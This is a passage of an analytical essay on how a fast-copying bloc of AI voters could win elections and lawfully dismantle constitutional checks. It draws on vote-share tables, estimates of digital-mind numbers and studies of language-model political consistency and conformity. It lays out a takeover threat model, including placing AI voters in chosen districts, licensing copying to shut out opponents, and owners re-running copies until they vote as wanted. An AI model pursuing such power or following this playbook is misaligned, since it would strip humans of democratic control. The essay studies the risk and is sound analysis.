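| 53 | 68 percent of seats, as in Hungary in 2010 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 66.7 | two-thirds of seats under proportional rules | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.80 |

The first two rows apply only if the other voters are as divided as the Turkish and Hungarian oppositions were. All the figures assume that every AI voter supports the same party, but no large group of new voters has stayed that united for long. If only 80 percent of AI voters supported the party, it would need 1.22 AI voters per human voter, instead of 0.70, to reach 53 percent of the vote with the support of a fifth of human voters.

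AI voters would have to outnumber human voters to reach 53 percent of the vote on their own. If 40 percent of human voters sided with them, they would need only a little more than one AI voter for every four human voters.

Turnout also matters, because these figures count only people who vote. If every AI voter takes part, the number needed for each eligible human is the figure in the table multiplied by human turnout. For example, 1.13 falls to 0.79 at the 70 percent turnout of Hungary's 2022 election, and to 0.52 at the 46 percent turnout of Venezuela's constituent assembly election in July 1999. High AI turnout is a reasonable guess, since voting might take software almost no time or effort.

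A population that keeps doubling can reach these levels faster than people expect. The next table starts with one AI voter for every 1,000 human voters and assumes no human support.

| Doublings | AI voters per 1,000 human voters | AI share of all votes (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 256 | 20 |
| 9 | 512 | 34 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 51 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 67 |

If the bloc doubled in size every four months, it would go from a negligible share of the vote to two-thirds in 44 months, within one four-year term. A year before reaching two-thirds, it would have only a fifth of the vote, and most people might still regard it as a minor party. If it doubled once a year, it would have less than 2 percent after four years, and humans would have time to react.

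### How many digital minds could there be?

Whether anyone could create enough AI voters depends on demand for digital minds and the supply of computer chips. Derek Shiller, of the research group Rethink Priorities, tries to estimate both in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026). He avoids the question of consciousness by defining digital minds through five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and develop, and flexible intelligence. A system needs several of these traits, but not all. A program that answered questions cleverly but had no lasting goals or personality would not strongly qualify.

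His first method looks at uses. For each possible product, such as a virtual friend, a tutor, a video-game character or a robot assistant, he estimates the number of potential customers, the date of the first viable version and the rate of adoption. He then adds up the results:

| Year | Median | Mean | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
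| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12 billion | 91 billion |

Shiller concludes that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The mean estimates are much higher than the medians because a few unlikely scenarios involve huge numbers of minds, such as AI workers or inhabitants of simulated worlds. The high estimates add together the 97.5th percentile for every product, so they correspond to a future in which almost every product becomes popular at once.

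In his second method, he multiplies the total computing power of the world's AI chips by the fraction devoted to digital minds, then divides by the computing power one mind needs. In his moderate scenario for 2035, 0.01 percent of the total could run 532 million minds as demanding as a small language model. But the computing power each mind needs is uncertain. If it were as much as he attributes to a human brain, the same hardware could run only about 745,000 minds, fewer by a factor of about 700.

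The medians would not be enough for a takeover if the minds were spread evenly around the world. With roughly six billion adults alive today, 253 million minds would mean one for every 24 adults. In 2050 there might be one for every five, which is roughly enough to win a referendum that 40 percent of human voters already supported, but far too few to win without human help.

Digital minds are unlikely to be spread evenly across countries, because Caviola and Saad's experts expected a few powerful ones, especially the United States and China, to produce most of the early minds. Shiller's median estimate for 2035 is 253 million digital minds. If all of them were in the United States and could vote, there would be 1.6 for each of the roughly 155 million people who voted in the 2024 presidential election. But many would be poor candidates for citizenship, since the most numerous types in Shiller's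 estimates include game characters that exist only while somebody is playing.

The AI systems that most resemble citizens are what Shiller calls free agents, which choose their own goals and act without close supervision. He expects fairly few of them, because companies have little reason to build them and they might be dangerous. But he notes that some could reproduce if no law stopped them, and their numbers could then become very large. His model does not include this possibility. It covers minds that people create to meet human needs, not minds that an AI party would create to win elections.

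The hardware needed to win an election with AI votes may be modest. About 5.7 million people voted in Hungary in 2022, so a party with no human support would have needed about 6.5 million AI voters to reach 53 percent. Shiller lists Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, at up to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. By his measures, a small language model needs about 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁵. About 2,000 of these chips could therefore run 6.5 million small models. If each AI voter needed as much computation as a human brain, it would take about 1.4 million chips, more than a quarter of the five million that Shiller roughly estimates the world could produce in a year.

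Real systems run well below these peak rates, which would raise both numbers. But the voters would not all have to run at once. If the law treated a stored copy as a citizen, its owner could start it on polling day, let it vote and then switch it off.

### Getting the vote

A government that expected to gain from AI voters would have the strongest motive to enfranchise them. Suppose a governing party has 45 percent of the human vote and faces a united opposition with 55 percent. It could win with just over one loyal AI voter for every ten human voters. Orbán's government gained in a similar way by giving the vote to Hungarians abroad. The party would probably expect to control the AI voters, as Papen expected to control Hitler, but they could keep multiplying after the election.

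A court could also help AI systems get the vote without intending to. Many constitutions give rights to "persons" or "everyone", and judges might hold that one particularly humanlike system is entitled to some of those rights. Even if the ruling did not mention voting, a government could read more into it than it contained, as Chávez did with a court ruling in 1999.

Once some AI systems could vote, power would depend on who controlled the voter register. Officials would have to decide whether one model that talks to 100 people as 100 different virtual friends is one voter or 100. Shiller counts such systems from the user's perspective, which makes 100. A government that relied on AI votes would have a strong incentive to count the same way, because that would give it more votes.

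### Winning office

In the first stage of a legal revolution, a movement wins office. An AI party could make unusually good use of a seat bonus at this stage, because AI voters could in principle register wherever someone rented them a server, including in the districts where their votes would gain the most seats. Human voters live where they do for many reasons, so parties that depend on them have to campaign in the districts as they find them.

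Suppose a country has 100 legislative seats and 100,000 human voters, all opposed to the AI party. Under proportional rules, the party would need 200,000 AI voters to win two-thirds of the seats. If the country instead had 100 single-member districts with 1,000 human voters each, the party could win 67 seats by placing 1,001 AI voters in each of 67 districts. It would need about 67,000 AI voters, a third as many, and would win with 40 percent of the national vote.

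The obvious defence, residence rules like those that stopped the Rajneeshees, might not keep out AI voters. An AI voter could easily show that it meant to stay, because its makers could create it on a local server and give it no wish to leave. Oregon's requirement of 20 days' residence would stop a mind from gaining votes by copying itself the night before an election, but not by copying itself a month earlier.

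### Removing the checks

With two-thirds of the seats in a single chamber like Hungary's, the party could rewrite the constitution as Fidesz did. If it had only a simple majority of voters, it could try Chávez's method and call a referendum on a constituent assembly. The table's threshold for a simple majority is one AI voter per human voter, or 0.60 AI voters per human voter if a fifth of the humans support the party.

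Rules that have restrained human movements might work less well against AI parties. Sweden requires an election between two votes on a constitutional amendment, a safeguard that depends on the electorate staying much the same. In the example above, an AI party with 51 percent of the vote at the first election would have 67 percent after one more doubling. Unless humans had kept control of copying, the delay would strengthen the AI party.

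Federal rules have a similar weakness. The US Constitution is one of the hardest to amend, partly because three-quarters of the states have to ratify any change. The 38 least populous states are enough, and they contain only about 40 percent of the country's people. If AI voters could settle anywhere, they could therefore outnumber the human voters in all 38 with only about four AI voters for every ten human voters nationwide. Before the states can ratify an amendment, it must be proposed, which normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress. Two-thirds of the state legislatures can instead require a convention to propose amendments. No state movement has completed the convention route, but it would probably be much easier for a party that controlled 38 legislatures.

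A party that controlled parliament could also use the courts to settle disputes about who counted as a voter. For example, judges it had appointed could rule that limits on copying violated an AI citizen's right to have children. That ruling would remove the main check on the party's growth without a constitutional amendment.

### Staying in office

The party could make its defeat unlikely by taking control of the right to copy AI systems. A licensing law might let approved systems multiply freely and refuse permission to any that supported the opposition. The party would then have closed the door behind itself, as Schmitt put it. The law might look reasonable, since many people who worry about AI voters also want the state to license copying, but it would protect whoever governed, including the AI party.

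The party could also reduce the number of human voters by requiring voters to pass a test of political knowledge. The test would not need to mention humans, just as South Carolina's literacy test did not mention race. Most people would fail a hard examination on the budget that most AI systems would pass.

A bloc of AI voters with a stable majority could win every election without changing the courts, the press or the voting rules. By Kelsen's test this would not be a revolution, because no rule would have changed illegally. By Schmitt's test the answer would depend on whether the AI voters could change their minds. If they could, humans would still have a chance of persuading them. If their designers had fixed their loyalty, the human minority would have no chance of winning an election, even though it kept all its political rights.

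## How do AI voters differ from the movements of the past?

The calculations of how many AI voters a party would need are based on all of them voting the same way. No large group of new human voters has done that for long. Copies of one program seem more likely to keep voting the same way, because they begin with the same opinions.

### Would copies vote alike?

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently, though the differences may be tiny. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), each model received the same profile of a survey respondent ten times, with the randomness set low, and predicted that person's answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97.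 GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. These scores measure how repeatable the models' predictions are, not how the models themselves would vote.

Models also answer fairly consistently when asked about their own outlook. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) asked eight models 42 questions about human nature, knowledge and society, ten times each. Each model's answers were consistent enough to distinguish it from the others, and all eight agreed on about half of the positions. For example, they all described the social and political order as unjust, but only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, favoured collectivism. A new version of a model need not break up a bloc either. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 were the only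 two models that took the same side on every issue.

Whether AI systems from rival developers would form rival blocs depends on what they vote on. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians also fill in. The leading models of 19 families agreed with one another more (92.3 percent) than politicians of the same party did (88.6 percent). American evidence is similar. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares 41 models with 60,000 survey respondents and places every model on the Democratic side, with the Grok models the most conservative.

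Barmettler then put 48 real Swiss referendums to the leading models, and this time they disagreed. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 98 percent of them and Grok in only 60 percent, though some models' training data may have included the results. Grok voted yes on three proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals alike. Mistral gave the same answer in all four national languages only half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98 percent of the proposals in the main test. In *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 94 percent of the time for one French election but only 1 percent of the time for Germany and Spain. The referendums are the better guide to how AI voters would behave, because each involves a decision on a concrete law. They suggest that AI voters would split into several blocs and often abstain.

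Copies of a single model could also come to hold different views as they read and discuss different things. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 percent. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its political answers after only reading long texts from the opposing side.

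AI voters would get much of their experience from the people they worked for. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious issues in three countries and found that they moved towards whatever politics the user professed. If the same happened in real elections, an AI voter in a conservative household would vote more conservatively than its copy in a less conservative one, and AI voters would mostly multiply the opinions of the humans around them. This would benefit whichever humans had the most AI systems, and a separate AI party would not necessarily emerge.

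In the same experiment, replacing one term with another, such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of paired questions for downloadable models and 4.2 percent for three closed commercial ones. Human voters respond to wording too, but copies of one model would probably all respond in the same direction, so whoever drafted a referendum question would have more influence.

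Copies of an AI start out united, but their different experiences divide them. An owner who wanted a loyal bloc could prevent this by erasing their memories or by starting fresh copies shortly before the vote.

### Would they follow one another?

Copies that have grown apart may still vote together if they can see what the others intend to do. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a model in a group and gave each a starting position on a two-sided question. They picked one copy at random, showed it everyone's current position, asked for its own, and repeated this many times. For nearly all combinations of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability *P* that a copy chose the first side followed the formula

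*P* = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1].

Here *m* is the group's opinion, from −1 when everyone backs the second side to 1 when everyone backs the first. The model's own leaning is *h*, and *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and the model leans slightly to the first side, with *h* at 0.1. In an evenly split group, the next copy chooses the first side with a probability of about 60 percent, and the group drifts toward that side. If 45 of the 50 copies already back the second side, the probability falls to about 6 percent. The group then stays with a position it would have rejected had it started evenly split.

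Groups of copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split on whether to classify people by biological sex or gender identity settled on gender identity. When 45 of the 50 copies started in favor of biological sex, almost every group stayed with that position. Adding 35 agents that never changed their position was enough to change a group's position, and the change lasted after those agents left. On renewable energy, the model's own leaning was so strong that even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

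This resembles Ermakoff's account of how the Centre Party's deputies decided in 1933. It also means that a united bloc can still be fragile, since a determined minority could capture it. But models do not all respond to pressure in the same way. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) concludes that their reactions are more complex than simply following the majority.

Conformity might also keep rival blocs apart. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given, and counted how often the model abandoned its own answer for theirs:

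| Who gave the wrong answer | Model followed them (percent) |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled participants | 13.3 |
| AI assistants, in a group that also included humans | 17.4 |
| Humans | 11.8 |
| A rival model family | 6.9 |

The figure for humans did not differ reliably from that for unlabelled participants, so the models favoured other AI systems without discounting people. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, they followed unlabelled participants only 6.7 percent of the time, and most of the differences between groups disappeared. Unlike most political questions, the questions had right answers, so the effect on voting could be larger or smaller.

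A secret ballot would weaken this kind of pressure because nobody could see a majority forming. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents that privately objected to a policy went along with it in public 55 to 65 percent of the time. The result is unsurprising because the agents had been instructed to fit in, but an AI voter's owner might well give it similar instructions.

### A takeover without threats

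Past movements turned to threats or a biased press when their votes fell short, as the Nazis did before the vote on the Enabling Act. A bloc of AI voters that doubled every few months could wait until it had enough votes.

A party supported by two-thirds of properly registered voters could take power more lawfully than Hitler did. The Enabling Act can be challenged on procedural grounds because, among other things, Communist deputies were excluded and commissioners cast votes in the Reichsrat. Such a party would not need these measures. Judges and officials who wanted to resist it would have no irregularity to cite, and they would break the law themselves if they refused to obey.

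But waiting makes sense only for a bloc that expects to keep growing. As it grew, its opponents would try to close the voter register, as Oregon's officials did. Its backers would then have a reason to hurry or cheat. The first illegal acts might also come from humans. In South Carolina in 1876, the opponents of a lawful new majority used violence.

Coercion could also take place inside the bloc, where outsiders would not see it. The secret ballot protects human voters because an employer cannot find out how they voted. But the owner of an AI voter could run a copy, ask how it would vote, and keep only the versions that gave the answer the owner wanted. The remaining AI systems would vote sincerely and would never have been threatened, so laws against voter intimidation might not apply.

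### Who would decide on the terms?

Hitler, Chávez and Orbán faced electorates that already existed. Humans would have to create AIs and then give them the vote, and could set conditions for doing so. The decisive choice would therefore come earlier than in past cases, while humans still cast every vote. By contrast, Hitler's government already controlled the police when the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act.

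A court could extend existing rights to AI systems before parliament decides whether to grant them. Duties such as holding fair hearings or paying wages might follow at once, and legislators would then have to take rights away instead of declining to grant them. AI systems could also gain rights in small practical steps, if companies found it useful to let them sign contracts and own property.

Rights are hard to withdraw once people rely on them, as Hungary's non-resident vote showed. South Carolina did take the vote from most of its Black citizens, but its methods are not a defensible model. Trying to withdraw the vote from AI voters would also give them a reason to unite, even if they had disagreed about everything else.

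Some philosophers deny that humans would be free to refuse AI systems political rights. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's view that a person is anyone with a sense of justice and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that an AI system could have both capacities without feeling anything, and would then be entitled to political rights. They think today's systems have neither and will probably acquire them only if developers deliberately build them in. If they are right, the free choice comes earlier, when developers decide whether to build such a system.

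In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) recommends not creating AI systems whose moral status is unclear. He admits that this could block valuable technology and would require companies and governments to cooperate, which is unlikely.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also ask whether humans and artificial persons would have to share a constitution, or could live side by side like two nations. Separate constitutions would stop either group from outvoting the other, but would not settle who controlled the electricity and hardware both depended on.

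### How many voters is a copying system?

"One person, one vote" works because officials can count people. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is a clear answer to how many persons make up a system that can copy itself at will and merge with its copies or with other systems. The mind in Schwitzgebel's example, which becomes a thousand minds before an election, might not merge back completely afterwards, leaving, say, 200 copies to lead separate lives.

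If all the copies share one vote, the 200 independent ones have almost no say unless they merge back, and Schwitzgebel compares merging to a death sentence. The problem is practical as well as philosophical, because the right number of votes could change between registration and polling day.

In *Ideas wanted*, an older online discussion about democracy among uploaded human minds, one participant proposes splitting a vote between an original and its copies, as with Emma and her 9,999 copies. Another would make new copies wait for the vote until they differed from the original. A third would replace elected leaders with a composite mind built from memories that everyone contributed. Duplicates would add little to it because they would remember mostly the same things. Schwitzgebel considers weighting each vote by the probability that the voter is a person, for example 15 percent.

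To compare these rules, suppose there are 1,000 human voters and ten AI systems with the right to vote, each of which has copied itself until there are 200 of it. All the copies vote together, and their number doubles every four months.

| Rule | AI share of votes with 2,000 copies (percent) | A year later, with 16,000 copies (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 67 | 94 |
| One vote per copy after a year's wait | 20 | 67 |
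| 15 percent of a vote per copy | 23 | 71 |
| One vote per lineage (a system and all its copies) | 1 | 1 |
| One vote divided equally among a system's copies | 1 | 1 |

Waiting periods and reduced votes only delay the result, here by about a year. The last two rules, one vote per lineage and one vote divided among the copies, prevent copying from adding votes. They differ when copies disagree. If 120 of a system's 200 copies prefer one party and 80 prefer another, a lineage that decides by majority gives its whole vote to the first party. Under the divided vote, the parties get 0.6 and 0.4 of a vote. The divided vote is fairer to copies that have come to disagree, since the lineage vote treats them as a bloc.

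AI voters could never gain enough votes by themselves to repeal a rule that keeps their share of the vote small. Under a waiting period, they would eventually have enough votes to abolish it. But a human party that expected to win AI votes could repeal either kind of rule.

These rules still depend on how the law defines a copy. If a developer registered 2,000 slightly different systems as separate lineages, AI voters would again have two-thirds of the vote. People in the uploaded-minds discussion pointed out that a test of how far a copy had diverged would encourage cheating. Minds could be built to pass it and still vote together as families. One participant added that if the state required new minds to differ politically from their originals, it might as well set policy itself without a vote.

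Even a fair count of individuals would not settle how to weigh the votes of minds that run at different speeds. A mind that runs ten times faster than a human experiences 40 years in a four-year term. One participant in the discussion suggested giving such a mind ten times the voting power, and another objected that if money could buy speed, the rule would give the rich more votes.

### Could a human minority win again?

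Hungarians removed Fidesz in 2026 because enough of its former voters changed their minds. Humans who lost to a bloc of AI voters could not repeat this by persuading one another. If AI voters cast two-thirds of all votes and vote together, even a unanimous human electorate loses. To win, the humans would need to persuade more than a quarter of the AI voters. If the number of AI voters doubled again, they would cast 80 percent of the votes, and the humans would need to persuade more than 37.5 percent of the AI voters.

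The Hungarian opposition could also lose three elections under Fidesz's rules and still try again. But humans facing a bloc of AI voters that kept doubling would be further behind at each election, unless the bloc ran out of hardware to grow on.

However, AI voters might be easier to persuade than people. In Geng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 changed its stated position 72.7 percent of the time after another model spent ten rounds giving it information in favour of the other side. Copies of the model that read the same argument might change sides in large numbers. This would help the human minority only if it could reach them. Magyar could tour the countryside and talk to whoever turned up. A human candidate might have no way to address voters running on a company's servers, while the company could talk to them at any time and change them back.

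### Would they want to remove the checks?

AI voters with the numbers to change a constitution might not want to change it. Some evidence suggests they would be cautious. If they voted as Grok and Mistral did in the Swiss referendums, they would reject most constitutional amendments, including those that removed checks and those that repaired damage somebody else had done.

AI voters could carry out a legal revolution for their own ends only if most copies shared political aims that lasted from one election to the next. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call present models "deeply inconstant", and the experiments on debate and reading support this description. Systems built to work autonomously for years might be more constant.

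AI voters would also have little reason to weaken checks that didn't obstruct their aims. A court that protected pensions would obstruct AI voters who wanted to spend the money on computing, and a limit on copying would obstruct nearly any group that wanted to grow. AI voters who mainly wanted honest government or cheap electricity would have little reason to weaken either. A bloc with a safe majority would have little to gain from rigging elections.

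Finally, AI voters would have to prefer removing the checks to living with them. Rawls thought that people accept fair rules partly because they are roughly equal in power, so nobody can dominate the rest and everyone needs the others' cooperation. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that this may not hold for minds that can copy themselves and live indefinitely. Such minds could still treat humans fairly, but they might have to do so out of principle, without the self-interest that helps keep humans fair. Even if each AI had good principles, that might not be enough, because the groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied sometimes settled on positions that their members leaned against.

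None of these conditions has to hold if the AI voters follow somebody's instructions, because the motive could then come from a party leader who wants to remove the checks, and the AI voters would only have to vote. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a one-sentence role as a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes, the models' answers on moral and social questions shifted noticeably, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined the role.
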